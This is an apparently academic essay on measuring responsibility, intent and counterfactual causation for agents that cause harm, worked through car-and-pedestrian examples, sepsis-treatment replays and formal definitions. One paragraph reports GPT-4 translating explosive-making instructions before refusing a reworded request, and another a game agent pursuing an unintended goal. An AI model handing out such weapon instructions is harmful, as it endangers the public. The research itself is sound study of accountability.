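*On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) defines three kinds of responsibility, each with a different assumption about the other agents. An agent has *active* responsibility if the others could not have prevented the outcome given what the agent did, but the agent could have helped to avoid it. It has *passive* responsibility if it could have prevented the outcome while the others' actions stayed fixed. It has *contributive* responsibility if it was a necessary part of a group whose actions brought about the outcome.

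These labels distinguish the two kinds of accident that the Shapley value treats alike. If either of two drivers could have averted a crash alone, both have passive responsibility and neither has active responsibility. If both had to act to avert it, both have active responsibility and neither has passive responsibility, because each driver's failure made the crash inevitable and neither could have prevented it alone.

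Developers face similar choices when a team of language-model agents fails at a task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, describes causal attribution in multi-agent decision-making as a theoretical foundation for diagnosing their failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations and no single root cause.

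Replays in this field can use policies other than the safest one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a failed run from the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In *MACIE* (2025), one agent switches to a baseline policy while the others respond. The baseline may be random behaviour, doing nothing, or an older version of the agent.

If car 2 still carries on at the icy junction, replacing car 1's behaviour with the safest action lowers the risk from 1 to 0.2. Replacing it with a baseline that brakes half the time lowers the risk only to 0.6. If the baseline is "doing nothing" and that means not braking, it matches what car 1 did, so the replay leaves the risk at 1.

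## Can the safest policy help to tell intended harm from accident?

The shares in the last two sections measure how much an agent's choices added to the risk, but not why the agent made them. A driver who runs someone down on purpose can get the same share as one who was looking at a phone. Criminal law treats the two very differently, ranking intended harm as the worst, followed by harm done knowingly, recklessly and negligently, as Ashton and Franklin (2025) describe in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*.

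In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) look for evidence of intent by comparing the agent with the safest policy and the policy most likely to cause the harm. An agent that wanted to cause the harm, and knew how, would act like the second policy.

### Between the safest and the most dangerous policy

The investigator needs an MDP of the events and the agent's complete policy π, including what it would do in situations that never arose. Other road users are part of the environment and move at random with known probabilities. For each state s, model checking gives three probabilities of eventually reaching the harmful states: P_min(s) under the safest policy, P_max(s) under the most dangerous one, and P_π(s) under the agent's own. The *scope of agency* σ is the gap between the two extremes, and the *intention quotient*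 ρ is the agent's position between them:

$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s),\qquad \rho(s)=\frac{P_{\pi}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}.$$

Suppose a driver approaching a crossing has one decision left, and a pedestrian at the kerb will step out with probability 0.5. If the pedestrian steps out, the car hits them with probability 0.1 when the driver brakes, 0.4 when the driver coasts and 0.9 when the driver accelerates. The overall collision probabilities are half as large, so P_min is 0.05, P_max is 0.45 and the scope is 0.40. Coasting has a collision probability of 0.20, which gives a quotient of (0.20 − 0.05)/0.40 = 0.375.

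On ice, the three probabilities might be 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9. A driver who accelerates has a quotient of 1 on either surface, but on ice the scope is only 0.05. The choice hardly affected the pedestrian's chances, so it is weak evidence of what the driver wanted.

For a whole path τ, the scope is the average over its states. The quotient is an average weighted by scope, which simplifies to

$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)\,\rho(s)}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\sigma(s)}=\frac{\sum_{s\in\tau}\big[P_{\pi}(s)-P_{\min}(s)\big]}{\sum_{s\in\tau}\big[P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)\big]}.$$

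A driver might have a quotient of 0.9 while the scope is 0.8, then behave as safely as possible, with a quotient of 0, once the scope has fallen to 0.1. The average weighted by scope is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.1) = 0.8, while a plain average would be 0.45. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends the method, Cano Córdoba (2025) describes such late caution as "too little and too late to exonerate the agent".

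In the published case study, a path with a scope of at least 0.5 shows evidence of intent if its quotient is at least 0.75, and evidence of no intent if its quotient is at most 0.25. Any other path is undecided, including that of the driver who became careful too late, because its average scope is 0.45.

The definitions set no time limit, which can produce absurd results. In the earlier example of the Road and the Edge, any driver who never parks eventually crashes, so even the most careful of them has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 on the Road, the same as a driver who is trying to crash. If parking is not an option, the quotient is 0/0. The method therefore suits encounters that end, such as a car passing a pedestrian, and needs a finite horizon in other cases.

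### Why one accident may not be enough

Just before a crash there is often little anyone can do, so the recorded path may have a small scope regardless of how the agent behaved. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore generate similar paths in altered circumstances and compute the agent's quotient on those too. An expert can suggest the changes, for example by asking what would have happened if the car had been slower, the pedestrian visible earlier or the road less slippery. A program can also vary chosen features within fixed ranges, or look for paths whose states are close to the recorded ones by some measure of distance. Computing such distances takes a lot of computer time, and it is hard to explain why two states count as close.

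In the thesis, when a program varies the features, the car and the pedestrian move exactly as recorded and only the surroundings change. Each new path must be possible in the altered model and still end in the harm. But it only has to be possible for some driver. The agent under investigation might have braked earlier on a dry road and never reached those states.

The program adds paths in batches and averages the scope and the quotient over all of them. It stops when it can reach a verdict using the thresholds or has added a maximum number of paths.

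### The pedestrian at the crossing

The case study simulates a road 60 metres long with a pedestrian crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view of the pedestrian, and part of the road is slippery. The car can brake, coast or accelerate, up to 5 metres per second. At each step the pedestrian moves one metre or stands still, with probabilities that favour using the crossing and avoiding the car. The model has about 120,000 states. (The printed definition of a collision requires the car and the pedestrian to be within 5 metres along the road "or" across it. This must mean "and", since otherwise a car 50 metres away could count as having hit someone.)

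On the recorded path the car hits the pedestrian, and its quotient is 0.73. The scope is only 0.18, so there is no verdict. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the position of the slippery stretch, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was in the way. They did not vary the car's speed. They added five paths at a time and averaged the results over five runs:

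| Paths | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the record) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The verdict after 21 paths and about five minutes of computing was evidence of intent. The quotient passed its threshold after the first batch, and the other three batches were needed only to raise the average scope to 0.5.

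Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared this agent with two others, which had looked almost the same on the recorded path. The descriptions in the table come from the thesis.

| Agent | Paths | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | no intent |

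The third result can also be evidence that the agent was trying to avoid a collision. Cano Córdoba proves that if one measures avoiding the harm instead of reaching it, the scope stays the same and the quotient becomes 1 − ρ, which is 0.86 here.

The researchers designed the agents to behave in these three ways, so the experiment shows that the method can recover built-in differences, but not that the quotient matches anyone's judgement of intent. Cano Córdoba notes that testing this would take an experiment in which people judge the same agents, and leaves it to future work.

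### How much depends on the investigator

Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests that everyone involved should agree on them beforehand, with stricter ones for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim. The choice matters a good deal, because with an upper threshold of 0.5 for the quotient, the agent that ignores the pedestrian would show evidence of intent. The thresholds correspond only loosely to standards of proof, because a quotient of 0.75 does not mean a 75% probability that the harm was intended. Nobody has yet measured how often agents with a given quotient intended the harm.

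The choice of scenarios can matter even more. For example, an agent that drives well but cannot see past the truck might have a quotient of 0.9 when the truck is there and 0.1 when it is not. This example assumes that the scope is always large enough for a verdict.

| Share of paths with the truck | Average quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.82 | intent |
| 50% | 0.50 | undecided |
| 10% | 0.18 | no intent |

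The two separate quotients are much more informative than any of these averages, since an agent that is dangerous only when something blocks its view probably has a perception problem. Cano Córdoba and colleagues sampled evenly from their ranges, but they also suggest favouring paths with a large scope. According to the thesis, these tend to have a dry road, a clear view and an incautious pedestrian, so favouring them would make this agent look innocent.

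An average also hides changes over time, so the thesis defines *commitment*. An agent is committed if, from some step onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the harm is still possible but not yet certain. This reflects the idea that someone who intends a result keeps working towards it. But every path that ends in a crash meets the definition as printed, because the starting step can be the crash itself, when the harm is already certain and the threshold no longer applies. A useful version would have to specify how early the commitment must begin.

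### Harm without aim

The quotient compares the agent only with the two extremes, not with the policies in between. Suppose a driver has ten possible manoeuvres. Nine hit the pedestrian with probability 0.9, and one is certain to miss. A driver who picks at random hits the pedestrian with probability 0.81, which gives a quotient of 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 with a scope of 0.9. By the case study's thresholds this is evidence of intent, even though the driver isn't trying to hit the pedestrian.

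MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random behaviour as the baseline instead. They ask how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision among m actions, where Q(a) is the probability that action a causes the harm, their measure is

$$\max_{\beta}\,E^{\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\beta}(a)+\log m\big],\qquad \pi_{\beta}(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}.$$

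The number β describes how strongly the agent's choices follow the goal, and it is negative for an agent that avoids the harm. The random driver scores 0. A driver who always picks the same one of the nine dangerous manoeuvres scores log(10/9) ≈ 0.11, and one who always picks the safe manoeuvre scores log 10 ≈ 2.30. Because hitting the pedestrian is so easy here, doing so is weak evidence of trying, while avoiding it is strong evidence of care. MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a small grid world, where the score of the best policy fell as they enlarged the target area. A weakness of their measure is that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions lead them to different parts of the environment.

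Neither measure can separate an aim from a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If no other choice of his would have endangered the car, his quotient for destroying it is 1. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also brought about that outcome. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

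This test would settle the undecided case at the crossing. An agent that ignores the pedestrian drives the same way whatever happens to them, so it does not intend the collision.

Ward and colleagues also apply the test to trained systems. One agent had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so collecting the coin had not been its aim. But the test can give wrong answers. The language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused to do so when the user claimed to know already how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look suspicious, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues prove that intention can be inferred from behaviour if the agent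 responds in the best possible way to every change in its environment, but few real systems do.

A court might not need to separate aims from side effects so sharply. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that the law also treats an extremely likely side effect of an intended act as intended, even if nobody wanted it. But the agent must have foreseen the side effect, and whether it did depends on what it believed.

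### What the agent believed

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that a policy does not reveal the agent's beliefs, so they claim only to find evidence of intentional behaviour. The thesis gives the example of a car that tries to obey speed signs but misreads "30" as "80". It speeds up to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30, so it appears to speed on purpose in the places where speeding is most dangerous.

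Faulty training can have the same effect. Cano Córdoba lists three reasons an agent that aims at a result may fall short of P_max: its training stopped too early, it has other goals, or it learned in a model that differs from the real world. Any of these could also push an agent with no harmful aim towards the harm. The comparison also makes a car with poor sensing look worse, because the safest and most dangerous policies can use the pedestrian's true position even when the truck hides the pedestrian from the real car.

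Varying the scenarios helps to some extent. If the car brakes in time once the truck is gone, the blocked view is a good explanation for the collision. A defect present in every scenario is harder to detect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy and environment does not determine its goal. A driver who wants to hit pedestrians and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid them but always picks the worst way to do it. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, and neither does preferring the simpler explanation, because the two are about equally simple. Inferring the goal requires an assumption about how competent and well informed the agent is. For a commercial car, engineers can often check such assumptions directly, for instance by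 testing whether its camera software reads signs correctly.

Cano Córdoba replies that the faulty car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose. Both pose the same systematic danger to other road users, so the finding is still useful when something has gone wrong. That shared danger is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker one for calling the harm intended. Cano Córdoba and colleagues wanted to measure intent partly because they think manufacturers should be held more strictly accountable for agents that harm intentionally than for those that harm through negligence, and a misread sign looks like negligence.

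The thesis suggests that negligent and reckless agents will tend to have quotients in the middle of the range, as the agent that ignored the pedestrian did, but the car with the faulty camera is a counterexample. Ashton and Franklin point out that negligence in law depends on what a reasonable actor would have done, not on the actor's state of mind. We can't determine what a reasonable actor would have done from either the safest policy or the most dangerous one.

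## Does a replay under the safest policy show what would have happened?

A driver accelerates towards a crossing and hits a cyclist. In that situation, accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and braking with probability 0.2, so braking is the safest action. Would braking have prevented this crash?

The replays in the previous sections gave a crash risk of 0.2 after braking. They start from the recorded state, change the action and redraw all the chance events. The result is an *interventional probability*, which means that if many drivers in that state braked, 20% of them would crash. But this driver accelerated and crashed, so something about the occasion, perhaps the cyclist's timing, made accelerating fail. The *counterfactual probability* is the probability that braking would also have led to a crash on this occasion, given that accelerating did.

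*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes predicting what an action will do ("effects of causes") from explaining a known outcome ("causes of effects"). Legal disputes about blame often concern the second kind of problem. Dawid thinks such problems require some counterfactual reasoning, and that people underestimate how hard they are to model properly.

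### Hidden variables

An MDP alone does not determine counterfactual probabilities. For that we need a *structural causal model*, which writes each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and of hidden random variables. For an MDP, the next state is

$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t),$$

where the hidden variable U_t stands for everything that affects this step and is missing from the state and the action. Once U_t has a value, nothing is left to chance. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use Judea Pearl's three steps to compute a counterfactual:

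1. Infer from the record which values of the hidden variables are still possible, and how likely each one is.
2. Change the action.
3. Predict the outcome from the new action and the inferred hidden variables.

A fresh replay does not use what happened to infer the value of the hidden variable. Suppose this variable has ten equally likely values, and accelerating leads to a crash for values 1 to 5. If braking has a 20% chance of a crash, it must lead to a crash for two of the ten values, but the MDP does not determine which two.

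| What makes each action fail | Braking crashes for | Counterfactual risk of braking |
|---|---|---|
| The same danger: the cyclist appears too suddenly | 1 and 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Unrelated dangers: a cyclist ahead, a van close behind | 1 and 6 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Opposite dangers: the cyclist crosses early or late | 6 and 7 | 0 |

The crash rules out values 6 to 10. In the first row, braking fails only when the cyclist appears so suddenly that accelerating would fail too, which happens for two of the five remaining values. In the last row, a car that accelerates hits the cyclist only if the cyclist is early, and a car that brakes does so only if the cyclist is late. This driver accelerated and hit the cyclist, so the cyclist was early and braking would certainly have prevented the crash.

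All three models agree with the MDP, so further crash statistics could not tell us which is right. Let p be the probability of a crash under the recorded action and q the probability under the alternative. If C is the counterfactual probability that the alternative would also have led to a crash, then

$$\max\Big(0,\frac{p+q-1}{p}\Big)\le C\le\min\Big(1,\frac{q}{p}\Big).$$

In the example, C can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive equivalent bounds and prove that narrowing them requires further assumptions. If we assume, for instance, that braking never causes a crash that accelerating would have avoided, C is exactly q/p, or 0.4. Epidemiologists often make a similar assumption about harmful exposures, called "no prevention". The assumption is less natural for cars, because a car's speed determines where it is when somebody else crosses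 the road.

A fresh replay can be wrong about this crash, but it is right on average. For drivers who accelerated without crashing, the risk if they had braked would have been 0, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the row of the table. Half of the drivers who accelerate crash, and the average risk of braking across both halves is 0.2 in every row. Oberst and Sontag prove the general result for whole paths and total rewards.

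The interventional and counterfactual probabilities are equal if the recorded action was certain to cause a crash, because we learn nothing about the hidden variable from a crash that had to happen. They are also equal if the outcome of the alternative is certain. The three crashes that Niu and colleagues simulated meet both conditions because their transitions are deterministic. The slippery crossing with the car and the lorry meets the first because a crash was certain once neither driver braked.

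All of this assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened. Tian and Pearl warn that this assumption fails for inherently random events, such as those in quantum mechanics. For most accidents, it is reasonable to treat the hidden variable as something definite that nobody recorded, such as the grip of the tyres.

### Was braking more likely than not to help?

Tian and Pearl study the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that the crash would not have happened without the driver's action. It equals 1 − C, so in the example it lies between 0.6 and 1. Braking would therefore probably have prevented the crash, whichever causal model is correct.

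Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk before holding somebody responsible for the harm. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious. If the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity must be above one half, but it can also be above one half when the increase is smaller.

A fresh replay can give the wrong answer to the court's question. Suppose accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. The replay still gives braking an 80% chance of avoiding a crash, but the probability of necessity could be anything from 1/3 to 1. It is 1/3 if braking fails only when accelerating would also have failed, in which case braking would probably not have prevented the crash.

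These bounds also assume that the hidden variable did not influence the driver's choice. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a painkiller to show what can happen otherwise:

| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign the drug at random | 16 | 14 |
| Patients choose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The experiment alone suggests that the drug is nearly harmless. It also shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. In a group of 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, half of whom take the drug, 28 would therefore die if nobody took it. Since 28 patients who refused the drug died, nobody who chose it would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both of the deaths among patients who chose to take it.

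The numbers are contrived, but the same problem could arise on the road. If the driver accelerated because of something the model leaves out, such as a van coming up fast behind, the ordinary crash rates for accelerating and braking do not apply to that driver. The state has to include anything that affects both the choice and the outcome.

### The Gumbel-max model

Researchers who want a single number have to choose a causal model. Many choose the *Gumbel-max model* of Oberst and Sontag. It gives every possible next state a score, equal to the logarithm of its probability plus random noise, and the state with the highest score occurs:

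$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\big\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+G_s\big\}.$$

The noise terms G_s are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, generated as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. With this noise, each state occurs with exactly its probability in the MDP. To compute a counterfactual, a program draws many sets of noise, keeps those that reproduce the recorded outcome, and recalculates the scores with the new action's probabilities.

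Oberst and Sontag chose this model for a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Changing the action can change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i. With two outcomes, stability implies the "no prevention" assumption, so the Gumbel-max model gives exactly 0.4 in the braking example.

With more outcomes, stability can leave the answer almost entirely open. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, in which the recorded action led to state 2:

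| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Two causal models that match these probabilities disagree about what would have happened. In one, the other action would certainly have led to state 3, and in the other, to state 4. Stability excludes state 3, because changing the action makes that state less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 the same. Among the stable models, the probability that the other action would have led to state 4 can still be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 3/13, or about 0.23, and no data about the MDP could show that this is better than 0 or 1.

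Oberst and Sontag proposed the model for finding faults in learned policies, where an error does less harm than in court. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learned a treatment policy from the records, leaving out the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status. The new policy scored higher on standard tests than the one that had produced the records, but was actually much worse. In about 10% of the cases, the replay indicated that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy. Examining one of these cases showed that the new policy would have mistakenly stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The replay would have been false as a finding about that patient, but it was useful because a doctor could check it against the patient's chart.

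### Bounds over all compatible models

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over all compatible causal models, rather than choosing one model. In principle this is an enormous optimisation problem, because each value of the hidden variable fixes a next state for every combination of state and action. Three states with two actions each require 3⁶ = 729 values, and ten states with four actions each require 10⁴⁰. The paper proves that short formulas give the exact answer using only the probabilities for the recorded action and the alternative.

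The bounds are often too wide to use without further assumptions, so the paper adds two conditions, stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that the recorded outcome be at least as likely in the replay as it would be in advance, and that any outcome that could have happened but did not be no more likely. The paper introduces this condition because the Gumbel-max model can violate it. In its example, two states are equally likely from the recorded position, and neither occurs. From another position their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which the Gumbel-max model changes to 0.35 and 0.65, although the record gives no reason to favour either state.

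The assumptions have the following effects on the braking example:

| Assumption | Counterfactual risk of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.4 |
| Stability for the recorded outcome only | 0 to 0.4 |
| The same, with monotonicity | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Stability for every outcome that could have been recorded | 0.4 |

Lally and colleagues' formulas, which give the third row, apply stability only to what was recorded, here a crash. A constraint on the other case would settle this example, namely that if accelerating had not led to a crash, braking would not have either. Monotonicity raises the lower limit to 0.2 and excludes the cyclist who crosses either early or late. That scenario is possible, so whether to assume monotonicity depends on the kind of accident. Lally and colleagues allow users to drop either assumption.

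Applying the formulas to every recorded step produces an *interval counterfactual MDP*, which is an interval MDP whose limits can change from step to step. Robust value iteration can then find the policy with the best worst-case result. In the introductory example, one action has an expected reward of 1.4 and another 1.02, so the first is better in advance. But on the recorded occasion, the first action led to the worst state, with a reward of 0. Repeating it in the replay would certainly lead there again, while the second has at least a 20% chance of a better outcome, so the second is the better choice in the replay.

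They compared their policies with those based on the Gumbel-max model, using 100 recorded paths for each task. The table gives the average reward under the least favourable compatible causal model and the average time needed to build the counterfactual MDP.

| Task | Reward, bounds | Reward, Gumbel-max | Seconds, bounds | Seconds, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 | 0.26 | 56 |
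| Grid, very random | −81 | −230 | 0.34 | 55 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 | 688 | 2,940 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 7.0 | 74 |

The new method was between 4 and 251 times faster because it replaces sampling with formulas. Its policies maximise worst-case reward, so they were bound to do better on that measure, and in the sepsis task the advantage was very large. Results on other measures were more mixed. For example, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over a sample of compatible models for one sepsis patient with a catastrophic outcome.

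Lally and colleagues also found that their bounds, averaged over many recorded paths, contain the true expected reward of a new policy. The Gumbel-max estimate comes close to it. This comparison is a sensible test of the calculations, but it cannot show which causal model is right, because every compatible model gives the correct average.

The remaining uncertainty can be large. In the very random grid, the average gap between the lower and upper probabilities was 0.55 with both assumptions and 0.65 with neither. In the predictable grid it was at most 0.10.

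More data narrows the bounds only up to a point. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to transition probabilities estimated from samples. For a policy with a true value of 333 in the predictable grid, the average bounds were 183 and 398 after 10,000 simulated paths, and 241 and 389 after a million. With the exact probabilities they were still 249 and 387, so most of the width left after a million paths comes from not knowing the causal model.

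The same work looks for the fewest action changes that would have improved the outcome under every compatible model. On one path that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in more than 60% of them took two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an investigator who relied on it could attribute a failure to a single mistake when correcting that mistake might not have been enough.

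### What happens to the shares of responsibility

Niu and colleagues calculate degrees of responsibility from fresh replays, so the shares divide the risk that the agents added, not the probability that safer choices would have prevented this particular accident. Sometimes this difference has no effect on the shares. Suppose a car and a lorry approach a junction, neither brakes, and they collide, although the probability of a collision was only 0.5. The table compares the fresh replay with two causal models that fit the same MDP.

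| Who brakes | Fresh replay | Braking fails only where not braking would | The lorry's braking fails only on other occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| only the car | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| only the lorry | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Shares of car and lorry** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

In the middle model, every risk is twice as large as in the fresh replay, because we divide each one by the 0.5 probability of the recorded crash. Both drivers' Shapley values double, so their shares stay the same. The shares also stay the same in any other single-step accident, if safer actions never cause crashes that the recorded actions would have avoided. With several steps, the scaling factor can differ between steps, so the shares may change.

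In the last column, the lorry driver could certainly have prevented this crash by braking, while the car driver would have had only a 40% chance. The lorry driver's share rises to 0.8. Swapping the two vehicles gives another compatible model, in which the car driver's share is 0.8. Under Lally and colleagues' two assumptions, the car driver's share can be anything from 0.31 to 0.69. The fresh replay gives only an equal split, without showing this uncertainty.

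Evidence about the hidden variable can reduce this uncertainty. If a dashboard camera shows that the cyclist in the first example crossed early, the investigator can add this to the state and no longer has to guess. Even partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains. Without such evidence, the investigator should report a range when assessing who could have prevented the crash.

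### When the fresh replay is the right one

Counterfactual probabilities are a poor guide to whether somebody chose well. Suppose the vehicle is at the Edge with one step left, where holding is safer than braking, and the driver holds but crashes anyway. In a counterfactual replay, holding again would certainly lead to a crash, while the probability of a crash after braking could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Braking can only look as good or better, so an investigator using this comparison could blame the driver for taking the safest action, because of something the driver couldn't have known. With a fresh replay, the investigator would compare the risks at the time of the decision, 0.1 for holding and 0.2 for braking, and find no fault.

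The same is true of choosing a policy for the future, although researchers in medicine disagree about this. According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Mueller and Pearl consider counterfactuals vital for good decisions, but their example uses information in the counterfactual analysis that it leaves out of the ordinary one. The paper proves that the two analyses always agree about whether a treatment is harmful when they use the same information. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and defend standard decision theory, which compares only the expected outcomes of each option. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by counterfactual criteria will in general lead to more deaths.

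In the example of the early or late cyclist, the crash rate falls from 50% to 20% if all drivers brake instead of accelerating, but different cyclists are hit. Suppose a rule weights each crash that braking causes three times as heavily as each crash it prevents. Braking then scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the rule favours accelerating, which leads to two and a half times as many crashes. If instead braking fails only where accelerating would also fail, it causes no additional crashes and the same rule favours braking. The recommendation therefore depends on a causal model that can't be tested with crash statistics.

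A court may need both kinds of probability. Oberst and Sontag note that establishing fault in a medical malpractice case requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" a breach of the standard of care. Whether the doctor took an unreasonable risk depends on what was known beforehand, while the "but for" test concerns what would have happened to the particular patient. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For the driver who crashed at the Edge, going fast instead of parking had added only 0.02 to the risk, yet parking would certainly have prevented the crash.

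## Is the safest possible behaviour a fair standard?

Parking would have prevented the crash at the Edge, but that does not show the driver should have parked. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (2026), Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues distinguish failing to choose the safest option from increasing the risk, and argue that different situations call for different tests.

### Failing to minimise a risk and adding to it

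In the first example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical adviser can prescribe treatment A, B or C. In the second, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its present speed, and it can keep that speed, speed up, or stop in a car park.

| Choice | Risk of harm | Failed to choose the safest option? | Increased the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | yes | no |
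| Treatment B | 30% | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no |
| Keep the same speed | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Park | 0 | no | no |

Gladyshev and colleagues think the adviser deserves blame for choosing A or B, even though both are better than no treatment. They are more reluctant to blame a car for continuing at its normal speed. The safest policy is therefore a sensible standard in the first example but an odd one in the second.

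The usual definition of responsibility in this field works poorly for both examples. Under this definition, a group is responsible for a harm if the harm happened, the group knew a way that was certain to prevent it, and no smaller group did. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so the adviser is never responsible. The car could have parked, so it is responsible for any accident it has, even at its normal speed.

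To replace certainty with risk, Gladyshev and colleagues define a group G as responsible for not choosing the safest option if

$$\exists r\,\Big(\Pr(\varphi)\ge r\,\wedge\,\mathsf Y\big(\exists\delta_G\,E_G[\delta_G]\Pr(\varphi)<r\,\wedge\,\forall H\subset G\;\neg\exists\delta_H\,E_H[\delta_H]\Pr(\varphi)<r\big)\Big).$$

Here φ is the harm, Y means "one step earlier", and δ_G is an action by the group. The brackets around δ_G mean "after this action, whatever everyone else does", and E_G means "everyone in the group knows that". The formula means that the risk is at least r, and that one step earlier the group had an action that all its members knew would keep the risk below r, while no smaller group H had such an action.

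The definition of responsibility for increasing the risk is similar, but r is now the risk one step earlier:

$$\exists r\,\Big(\Pr(\varphi)>r\,\wedge\,\mathsf Y\big(\Pr(\varphi)=r\,\wedge\,\exists\delta_G\,E_G[\delta_G]\Pr(\varphi)\le r\,\wedge\,\forall H\subset G\;\neg\exists\delta_H\,E_H[\delta_H]\Pr(\varphi)\le r\big)\Big).$$

The knowledge requirement excludes safer options that the agents could not have identified. Gladyshev and colleagues compare this to a locked safe. Some combination opens it, but a person who does not know the combination does not know how to open the safe.

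A drawback of comparing the risk with its level one step earlier is that continuing to speed does not increase the risk, so if a driver speeds for an hour, this definition clears them for every minute except the first. It also clears an adviser who prescribes treatment A instead of C.

Gladyshev and colleagues discuss two further tests. The first sets a fixed limit on risk and holds a group responsible if it exceeded the limit when it could have stayed within it. They object that laws against endangering people rarely specify a probability. The second allows a tolerance ε. In effect, an agent is responsible only if its risk exceeds that of the safest option by more than ε. With a tolerance of 0.002 percentage points, an agent is still responsible for choosing treatment A or B or for speeding up, but not for keeping the same speed. A single rule then gives the intuitive verdict in both examples,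 but someone has to choose ε.

All these tests have yes-or-no answers. At the slippery crossing where neither the car nor the lorry braked, each driver could have guaranteed a lower risk by braking, and the two together could have guaranteed an even lower risk. Each driver, and the pair as a group, is therefore responsible for not choosing the safest option, but the definition provides no rule for dividing any costs between them.

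### Blame when nothing goes wrong

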